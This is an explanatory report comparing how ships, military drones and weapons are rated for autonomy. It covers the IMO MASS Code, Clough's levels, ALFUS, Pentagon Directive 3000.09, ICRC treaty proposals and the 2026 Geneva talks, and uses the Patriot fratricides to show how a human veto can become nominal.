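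When one radio link fails, the other takes over. The Code requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, so the ship continues in a degraded state. If the second link also fails, the ship is outside its envelope and enters a fallback state: it slows down, leaves the shipping lane and holds position in an agreed waiting area. It is supposed to notify its operators, but with both links down it can't. The operators ashore can see only that the link is down, and they have to assume that the ship is following its plan.

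If the engine now fails and the ship begins to drift, the contingency plan takes effect. The ship might drop its anchor by itself while the remote centre asks the coastguard for a tug. The master remains responsible throughout but cannot give the ship orders. Once a secure link returns, the operators check the ship's condition and return it to normal operation. Near the destination, a master and crew board to take it into port.

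If both links had failed in coastal waters while a person was steering from ashore, the ship would have needed much the same automatic response. A remotely steered ship therefore needs some ability to act alone, even if it never uses that ability in normal operation. Spacecraft need a safe mode for a similar reason, however closely people on the ground control them.

Space engineers also specify how many days a craft must be able to manage without contact. The MASS Code requires machinery to tolerate a lost connection, and after a security incident the ship must be able to stay in its fallback state until secure contact returns. But the Code's model record has no entry for how long the ship can manage alone. That limit matters because holding position burns fuel, and some ships may be able to wait three days but others only three hours.

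### Can a supervised ship be autonomous?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code seems to contradict itself by defining autonomous equipment as working without human intervention while requiring that the people responsible for the ship be able to supervise and override it. She doubts that a completely autonomous function, as the Code defines it, can exist in practice. She analysed an advanced draft, but the adopted Code has the same tension. It states that operating without any human interaction "has limitations", and that the people responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over.

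The best reply is that the definition applies to equipment and the oversight requirement applies to the people around it. A system can determine an action without human intervention while a person watches and does nothing. A lift is automatic even though it has an emergency stop button. The Code also records who performs a function separately from who supervises it, which would be pointless if supervision made the function non-autonomous. In Johnson and colleagues' terms for robots, the software can be self-sufficient at a task without being free from outside control.

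This reply works for avoiding collisions but less well for planning the voyage. Software may draw up the whole plan, but the master must approve it before the software can use it. The planning counts as autonomous only because, under the Code, analysis alone qualifies as a control action. If a flag state also required approval for every change of course, Friedman would be right about most of navigation.

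She also asks whether software could run the remote centre. The adopted Code rules out a centre run by software alone, because it defines a remote operator as "a qualified person" and requires a human master. She reads safe manning as requiring people on board, but the Code allows "onboard crew and/or remote operators" to make up the minimum.

On the invented voyage, the ship was furthest from human control when both links had failed. A ship approved under the Code may have to cope without any possibility of human intervention, but only as a fallback or in an emergency. This fits what the industry seems to expect. *MASS Momentum* (2026), by Kei, a vice president at the classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. The container ship *Yara Birkeland*, well known as an autonomous ship, has operated under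 human supervision since 2022, according to Kasimatis in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*.

Keeping a human master also helps with the legal problems described in the treaty review. A court can ask whether a master was negligent, which it can't sensibly ask about software. Friedman gives the example of pollution, which the Convention on the Law of the Sea treats as something humans cause. If a ship leaked oil without any human involvement, somebody could argue that the leak wasn't legally pollution. That argument seems weak because states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from ships, and a responsible master would weaken it further.

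The Code is less clear about how closely anyone has to watch. A remote operator who is "prepared to take over" could be watching constantly, like a Level 2 driver, or waiting for a request, like a Level 3 driver. The Code does require "ample time" for the operator to understand the situation, and at sea there is often enough of it. Two ships six nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 12 knots each would meet in 15 minutes. If they were half a nautical mile apart in a channel, they would meet in 75 seconds. A driver may have only a few seconds to take over.

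One operator might watch a single ship continuously while another waits for alarms from five, yet both could appear in the model record as "remote operator, shore centre". The manning documents and the centre's plan for sharing watches should show some of the difference, but they set staffing and duties, so they can't show how much attention an operator is paying. Kasimatis, who writes for the classification society DNV, lists human oversight and intervention among the open questions.

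## Military vehicles: scales of capability, and why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The scales for cars and ships began with questions about legal duties, but the early military scales came from laboratories and purchasing programmes, which wanted to know how much a machine could do. In these military scales, the use of weapons was one skill among many. The Pentagon put its rules on the use of force in a separate directive, first issued in November 2012.

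### Eleven levels for drones

In 2002 Bruce Clough, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published a scale of "autonomous control levels" in a conference paper called *Metrics, Schmetrics!* For each level, Clough listed what an aircraft needed in order to observe, orient, decide and act. Proud and colleagues at NASA divided spacecraft functions in the same way a year later. In simplified form, the levels are:

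| Level | Name | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Obeys a pilot on the ground |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Flies a route loaded before take-off, with a preset plan for aborting |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Checks its own condition and accepts new plans from the ground |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Compensates for most control failures and goes home if it can't finish |
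| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Replans its own route when something changes |
| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Detects other aircraft, avoids them and follows a plan assigned to the group |
| 6 | Multi-vehicle cooperation | Plans routes jointly with the group to reach an assigned goal |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Predicts enemy movements over a limited area and time |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers the intentions of others nearby and chooses targets of opportunity |
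| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Pursues a strategic goal with the group, without supervision |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Understands the whole battlespace and needs little guidance |

A drone had to handle more by itself to gain a level. If ice builds up on its wings and it can't hold its planned altitude, a level 1 drone has only its original route and its plan for aborting. At level 2, it detects the problem and can receive a new plan from the ground. At level 3, it adjusts its controls, works out whether it can still finish the job, and flies home if it can't. At level 4, it plots a lower route and continues.

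From level 5 up, the scale mostly grades groups of aircraft. A lone aircraft that flew for a week and replanned its mission every hour would have trouble getting past level 4, because it would have no others to coordinate with. The scale also lists choosing targets alongside planning routes, without marking it as a different kind of decision.

The Pentagon's roadmaps for unmanned aircraft used a similar ladder, with "fully autonomous swarms" at the top. Clough's *UAV Swarming?* (2002) gives a reason to doubt that swarms belong there. It defines swarming as getting "a bunch of small cheap dumb things" to do the job of an expensive smart one. Each member reacts to its immediate surroundings without any plan, much as an ant follows a trail. Smarter machines that have plans and specialised roles form a team instead.

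A swarm member of this kind has no route to replan, so on its own it would fall short of level 4, yet the swarm might search a whole valley without supervision. Swarms appealed partly because they could avoid the cost of reaching higher levels. Clough estimated that the control software for an autonomous aircraft could exceed 4.5 million lines, which at about $600 a line would cost $2.7 billion. Simple reactive rules need much less code, but they make it impossible to predict exactly what the swarm will do.

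### ALFUS: three scores instead of one

By 2003 several US agencies had written their own autonomy levels. In July of that year, specialists from more than 20 government organisations met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on a common framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Huang (2004), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, names the framework's first client as Future Combat Systems, a large Army programme that included a family of robots. Clough was one of the contributors.

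The second volume, by Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), uses a washing machine to explain why one score is not enough. The machine needs no help during a wash, but that alone doesn't make it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore scores the difficulty of the job and of the surroundings as well as independence from human help, each typically from 0 to 10.

Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, the amount of teamwork and the need to replan. Functions such as lethality, communications and surveillance also add to it. Human independence depends on measures such as the share of mission time in which people intervene and the share of the plan they write. In the upper part of the scale, people are involved for 6% to 35% of the time, and at 10 they are involved for almost none of it.

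The third axis, environmental complexity, was originally called "environmental difficulty", but the group dropped that name as too subjective. One proposed measure divides the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in 20 works, the ratio is 20, and if none does, it is infinite. But a railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, so the group proposed a separate rating for how hard the correct move is to carry out.

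Huang and colleagues also considered whether to add the three scores together, and gave three very different sets that all total 15. Two invented robots show the problem:

| | Fence patroller | Route scout |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | 5 | 5 |
| Human independence | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The patroller follows a fence across rough ground, looks for gaps and rarely needs a person. The scout works with other robots on similar ground to find a safe route for a convoy, but an operator makes or approves most of the decisions by radio. The total doesn't show that the patroller can carry on if an enemy jams the radio while the scout probably can't, or that the patroller can't find a route for a convoy.

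Weighting the axes doesn't solve this. If human independence counts three times as much as each of the other axes, the patroller averages 6.2 and the scout 4.2. If mission complexity gets the extra weight instead, the patroller drops to 3.8 and the scout rises to 5.8. The working group had no agreed guidelines for choosing weights. One example of its scoring tool multiplied one score by 1.2 and divided the sum by the number of scores, so two perfect 10s would have averaged 11.

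Averages can also hide a weakness that would stop the mission. A robot with poor perception can't carry out complex tactics, however good its tactical software is. In such cases, Huang and colleagues suggested using the lower score instead of the average. They thought a single index for the whole system was probably too simple.

Even the separate scores are hard to compare between machines. The group asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot if both are fully independent of people. They might score the same on the human-independence axis alone. Environment scores are also hard to compare, because a large vehicle may cross a ditch that stops a small one but be too wide for a narrow bridge.

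Workshop notes published by NIST record a dispute over a scale that NASA was developing. Management liked being able to say "my vehicle is a 5", but developers resisted reducing their separate scores to a single number.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

The Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did little to help designers and were in some ways counter-productive.

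Part of the objection was that a vehicle doesn't stay at one level. Software may fly a drone between waypoints while people study its video, and a pilot may then land it by hand. Sheridan's levels describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. The Board thought planners had misread them as a roadmap in which each level was a harder stage of development than the last.

The Board also argued that such roadmaps led programmes to build functions for the computer instead of working out how it and its operators could best do the job together. The armed forces then needed extra people to fill the gaps. For example, plans for surveillance drones had assumed 20 continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. Extra data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data it collected reached soldiers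 on foot.

These figures show that "unmanned" aircraft can need a great many people. They are weaker evidence against levels, because the Board also blamed wartime urgency, which had put drones into service before anyone had worked out how to staff and use them. This rush would probably have caused shortages whatever scale the designers had used.

Another concern was that a scale ending in "full autonomy" made commanders fear machines that nobody controlled. The Board replied that people supervise every system to some degree, and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

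ALFUS avoids some of these problems because its scores can change during a mission and can apply to single tasks. But a robot still scores higher for needing people less. If it asks an operator about a suspicious object, the time the operator spends answering counts against its independence, even if asking was the right decision. ALFUS partly makes up for this by also giving credit for contacting the right person.

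### Three views of a design

In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine every system in three ways:

| View | What the designer considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive echelon | How people and computers share the work of the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander | Software could help a commander assign dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets, which staff often did largely by hand |
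| Mission timeline | How that division changes between the start, middle and end of a mission | Software could take off and land as well as follow a route |
| Trade-offs | What an improvement in one respect costs in another | Software tuned for expected conditions may cope badly with surprises |

The timeline view helps to find savings that a level for the whole vehicle would miss. The Board reported that shifting the Predator's take-offs and landings from people to the aircraft could save 30% of its operating costs. The technology to do this already existed, but a programme trying to move the whole aircraft up a level might have spent its money on something much harder.

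The echelon view can do the same for small drones. Two soldiers often operated a drone together, one flying it and the other watching the video. The Board believed existing software could plan the search and flag objects of interest, so that one part-time operator could look after several drones.

The framework's weakness is that it has no pass mark. Two engineers could examine the same drone from all three views and disagree about whether it was good enough. That may not matter much during design, but it matters when the government has to decide whether a contractor has delivered what it promised.

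### The case for levels in a contract

A buyer usually has to state what it needs before any contractor has built it. Huang and colleagues report that military users had struggled for years to find a common way to do this. The users wanted a short description for senior decision-makers and a detailed one for engineers and testers. Contractors on Future Combat Systems proposed five levels of human control, from remote control to autonomous operation.

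The best argument for levels is that they can set minimum scores on separate axes. Suppose the Army wants a robot that scores at least 4 for mission complexity, 7 for environmental complexity and 6 for human independence. A contractor offers one that scores 6, 4 and 7. Both sets total 17, but the robot falls three points short on environmental complexity. ALFUS treats such a gap as a sign of risk, so the buyer knows what to ask about before signing. The Board's three views would not reveal the shortfall as quickly.

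This works only if different testers would give the same robot roughly the same scores. ALFUS could not yet ensure that in 2007, since some of its scales were still "to be defined". Two years later the Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, the framework's first client. Some of the people who developed ALFUS later turned to measuring performance in context, in *Performance Measures Framework for Unmanned Systems (PerMFUS)* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2012).

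According to guidance from the Air Force Institute of Technology, when software replaces an operator, the operator's judgement and tactics have to become part of the system. A requirement such as "human independence of at least 6" doesn't describe good judgement, and a better scale wouldn't either. Minimum scores can help a buyer compare bids, but the contract still needs to describe the behaviour the buyer wants. The Board's criticism of levels is more convincing when they are used to plan technology development than when they are used to compare bids.

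### What programmes did after 2012

The Board could only advise, but the Pentagon's researchers took up some of its ideas. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the Board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework as the starting point for the department's research. However, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that discussed the Board's study still treated autonomy as a progression, describing the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

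The Air Force Research Laboratory, where Clough had devised the 11 levels, later described its Skyborg programme by what the aircraft did. The laboratory said that in an October 2021 test, two MQ-20 drones flew autonomously and exchanged data to coordinate their flight. They obeyed navigation commands and stayed inside set boundaries while people monitored them from the ground. The coordination resembles Clough's level 5, but that level also requires an aircraft to diagnose its own faults and compensate for most of them, which the laboratory's description doesn't mention. The list of behaviours is more informative than a rating of level 5 would have been.

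Dropping levels didn't produce a common language. Another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that planners, operators and engineers urgently needed a shared framework to prevent mistrust and miscommunication.

Current American testing practice focuses on tasks and evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends certifying systems for particular tasks and building an assurance case, which resembles the safety case in the new UN rules for cars. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. It notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers. The guidebook still includes a diagram of "Levels of Human Interaction".

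The European Defence Agency has its own taxonomy. NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, has used five numbered levels, but they grade how much access a control station has to a drone, which may belong to another country. At level 2 the station receives data directly from the drone, and at level 5 it has full control, including launch and landing. A drone that a pilot flies entirely by hand can therefore be at level 5.

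## Weapons: which decisions about force need a person

If the concern is who decides to use force, a landmine is more autonomous than an armed drone whose operator picks every target. Once a soldier has armed the mine, nobody decides whom it will kill. The drone is far more capable, since it may fly itself for hours, replan its route and land unaided. The mine has no engine, camera or map, and would score close to zero on Clough's scale for aircraft.

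The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has argued that the debate should concentrate on two functions, selecting targets and attacking them. It considers autonomy in movement or navigation irrelevant. The reason is partly legal. The law of war requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to aim at military targets, hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take feasible precautions, and good navigation fulfils none of these duties. An attack also cannot be undone, whereas a probe that enters safe mode gives its controllers time to correct a mistake.

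### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses three terms that Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) popularised while calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They describe a person's position in relation to an attack:

| Position | Selecting the target | Engaging it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon may do it | Only on a person's command | No attack |
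| On the loop | The weapon does it | The weapon does it, but a person can override it | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | The weapon does it | The weapon does it, without human input | The attack goes ahead |

Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop resembles moving from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, because the system no longer waits for the person's approval and acts unless the person objects.

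Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers weapons whose human supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop, so a stop button does not always put a person on the loop. This qualification is sensible but makes the categories harder to apply, because two inspectors could agree on how a weapon works and still disagree about whether four seconds is enough time to supervise it.

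The terms also don't define how specific a person's choice must be. A commander who orders a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley has given a command, but hasn't seen the tank the weapon will hit. American policy has a rule for this case.

### A threshold for review

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It revised the policy in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Breaking Defense, a news site, reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits.

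The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile.

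The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If an operator sends a missile against the six tanks now crossing a bridge, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it decides which of the six to hit. If the operator instead orders it to hit any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous.

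This distinction depends on who chooses the target, not on whether anyone can stop the weapon. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if the operator chose its target, even if nobody can recall it. If a ship's gun picks its own targets, it is autonomous even with a sailor ready to stop it, and the Department of Defense puts it in a category of autonomous weapons called "operator-supervised".

The directive's best-known requirement applies to both kinds. Designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't set out a scale of these levels, and its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The requirement doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on.

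This vagueness is useful because the right amount of judgement for stopping a missile may be wrong for bombing a town, but it also makes the requirement hard to fail. Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

Autonomous weapons normally need two rounds of approval from three senior officials. The heads of policy and of research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review a weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces can field it, the head of acquisition takes the research chief's place. The officials check the provision for human judgement, the risk to anyone who is not a target, the test results and the legal review, among other things. The Department of Defense exempts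 four groups from this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

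The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities.

The directive therefore sets a threshold for review but does not rank weapons by level of autonomy. Suppose one weapon attacks radars within a 5-kilometre circle for ten minutes, and another hunts vehicles across a province for a week. Both need senior review, and the directive rates neither as more autonomous than the other. The officials approve or reject each weapon for a stated use. If the armed forces later make substantial changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, the weapon needs a new review.

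Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. Officials still refused to discuss individual weapons after the policy was revised, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The lack of known cases may mean that the exemptions covered everything the armed forces wanted, or that the reviews were secret.

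### Limits on targets, time and place

The ICRC also begins with selecting and engaging targets, but it proposes legal limits on use instead of an internal review. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that a person activates and whose sensors then trigger an attack when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the heat of an engine. The definition includes weapons that don't use AI, such as a mine whose target profile is a certain weight on the ground.

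The user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC insists that a person must still judge whether the attack is lawful, so the user has to make that judgement at activation for every strike that may follow. The longer the weapon operates and the wider its search, the more the facts can change after that judgement.

The risk can grow quickly with the area and duration of a weapon's search. As a hypothetical example, suppose civilian lorries that fit a weapon's target profile appear at a rate of one an hour in every 50 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour would meet 0.1 of them on average, while one that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours would meet 10. Both weapons could run the same software and sit at the same level on any scale of capability.

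The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon. One kind is unpredictable weapons, whose users can't understand, predict and explain what they will do. The ICRC thinks this group is likely to include weapons that use machine learning and some swarms. The Pentagon's old roadmaps put swarms at the top, so the treaty could ban the weapons that a capability scale ranks as most advanced.

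The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may detect the same shape and weight as before. A tank's status changes less easily, and the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature. But it would limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it attacks, and would allow its use only where there are no civilians. People should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

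Older treaties have used limits like these. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if their users lost control of them. The later convention on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition aims at a single object and can destroy itself. The ICRC offers these rules as precedents. They restrict what a weapon may do without defining how autonomous it is.

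### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Some warships carry a radar-guided gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically while sailors watch. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. Suppose a crew launches one to hunt for military radars across 100 square kilometres for two hours, with no radio link. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes reports of munitions that could attack without a data connection, a capability known as "fire, forget and find".

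| Test | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the person | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Category in Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Senior review in the Pentagon | Exempt | Required |
| ICRC: targets | Missiles, which are acceptable | Military radars, which are acceptable |
| ICRC: time and area | The period of a threat, close to the ship | Two hours and 100 square kilometres, possibly too much |
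| ICRC: civilians | Usually absent on the open sea | Acceptable only if none are present |
| ICRC: intervention | Sailors can switch it off | No link, so it must be able to destroy or disable itself |

Small changes can alter these answers. If the munition has a video link and can strike only a radar that its operator has picked, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If it also has a mode in which it picks its own target, it needs that review. The gun loses its exemption if the navy intends it to select people as targets, and the ICRC would ban that use.

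The gun's exemption also covers the defence of an uncrewed vessel, where the supervisor may be hundreds of miles away. The test is still whether the designers provided a way to intervene in time. But unlike the sailor on the crewed ship, who can look out of the window, the distant supervisor depends on a radio link that an enemy will probably try to jam.

### When the veto is only nominal

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on the ship's radar 9 kilometres away. It will hit in 30 seconds. If six arrive together, the sailor supervising the computer has an average of 5 seconds for each. Drivers in simulators needed about 2.7 seconds on average just to resume control of a car, and the sailor also has to work out whether the computer is wrong. So the sailor's main decision may be whether to turn on the automatic mode beforehand.

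Extra time to decide helps less than one might expect. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet didn't answer the battery's identification signal. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

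The crew launched the missile, so people were in the loop, but they had little information besides the system's own classification. They were in a similar position to the resident who approves a smart thermostat's plan with no way of knowing that its sensor is wrong. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

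On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a false missile track appeared on the radar, and headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Nobody ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved had kept a veto by leaving the launchers on standby, and apparently gave it up without realising.

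Errors like these can be common even when a classifier is very accurate. If radars make a million observations of friendly aircraft during a war and the software mistakes one in 100,000 for a missile, it produces 10 false alarms. If the enemy fires 10 real missiles, half of all the alarms are false, and a crew that trusts every alarm will be wrong half the time.

A useful veto therefore requires an independent source of information, such as a second sensor or a call to headquarters, and enough time to consult it. The Patriots also destroyed real missiles in 2003, and a crew that hesitated over each alarm might have let one through to a crowded base. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, users must take precautions however fast the weapon is. They may have to choose a slower weapon if using it is feasible and would allow someone to prevent harm to civilians.

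### Precision, speed and the case for prohibition

Governments' clearest reason to want autonomous weapons is missile defence, where a person may react too slowly to save a ship. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that needs a person to approve each attack cannot attack once the enemy cuts its link.

The United States has also made a humanitarian case for autonomy in weapons. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, it argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate, help commanders notice civilians and let munitions disarm themselves. It also argued that a frightened soldier acting in self-defence may shoot first at an approaching car, while a robot can wait because no one dies if it is destroyed.

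Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept that machines aim well and still object, because accurate aim doesn't stop a weapon from selecting the wrong target. A very accurate missile that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier will hit the bus. The ICRC is mainly concerned that the weapon selects the target and that its user can't know in advance what it will select. It adds that these weapons are less reliable in combat than in peacetime tests, because an enemy tries to deceive them. It also considers autonomous attacks on people ethically unacceptable, however good the sensors are.

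The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is strongest for those with narrow tasks, and the ICRC's proposal would allow many of these. Its restrictions closely match how armed forces already use most autonomous weapons, which is against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a person watching. There is more disagreement about weapons that search for targets across a wide area or attack people, because the claim that they would reduce civilian deaths still rests mostly on forecasts.

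Enforcement is a problem for any ban. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up landmines before their likely opponents do, but says bans have worked best when states agreed to them before anyone had fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers. It is too late to do this for the simpler autonomous weapons, which have already been fielded.

### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most support. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists ten countries that were investing heavily in the technology in 2023 and had consistently resisted talks on a binding treaty. They include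 the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. In December 2024, it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they renewed their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

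The convention's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in November. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the technology. Opposition from those two countries and other military powers prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations.

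The members instead gave the convention's group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft "an international instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 states in favour of a treaty, although JURIST describes them as supporting or being open to negotiations. That is most of the convention's 128 members, but the figure is the campaign's own count, not the result of a vote.

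Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts now have a deadline for writing a text, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. argument over autonomous weapons extended to the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed two safeguards, one against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and one against using them for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March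 2026, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

Under the "any lawful use" policy, the law and the government's own rules set the limits on force. One argument for this is that elected governments and their commanders, not suppliers, answer for how a country fights. An argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and can decline to supply it for that use. Relying on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 would not have settled the matter, because Anthropic's safeguard was stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that pass its review.

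The two sides also lacked a common definition. The directive defines "autonomous" weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones. The ship's gun is autonomous under the directive, but fully autonomous in Human Rights Watch's sense only if its supervision is too limited to count. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed this lack of agreement.

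An AI model could also influence an attack without controlling a weapon. Suppose it reads thousands of reports and lists 50 buildings to strike, and an officer approves all 50 in ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. The officer has selected the targets, so the missiles are semi-autonomous under the directive. The ICRC likewise treats software that advises people on targets as a separate subject. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

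On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the order also required agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over force.

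The deadline fell in early September, so a new text may already have replaced the 2023 rules. The armed forces are also reorganising around these weapons. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the command's planners now had deadlines. Because the directive sets a threshold for senior review and lists exemptions, changing a few words in that list could release a whole class of weapons from review even if the weapons stayed the same.

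## One machine on four scales, and why the scales diverged

An uncrewed supply ship of 800 gross tonnage carries food and spare parts between two islands. A person in an office steers it with a joystick, watching video from its bridge. If the radio link drops, software on the ship takes over, steers around other vessels, goes to an agreed waiting area and holds position until the link returns. The ship is hypothetical, but its features are ordinary. The spacecraft, car, shipping and weapons industries would each classify it differently.

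### Four classifications of one ship

The ship is at Degree Three on the list IMO drew up for its treaty review, because people elsewhere control it and no seafarers are on board. During a link failure it is arguably at Degree Four, since its own software makes the decisions. In normal operation the software does not affect the rating. Removing it would make the ship more dangerous but leave it at Degree Three.

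The road equivalent is an empty van that a person in an office steers and brakes by radio. It could be at Level 0, like an ordinary van with a driver at the wheel. A note in SAE International's *J3016* (2021) gives the reason: "Remote driving is not driving automation."

The van's behavior after losing its link could change that. If it just brakes to a halt, it probably stays at Level 0, because the levels leave out such emergency functions. If software drives it through traffic to a parking place, with nobody able to take over, the software looks like a Level 4 feature that switches on only when the radio fails. The van would then operate at Level 0 nearly all the time and at Level 4 for a few minutes a year.

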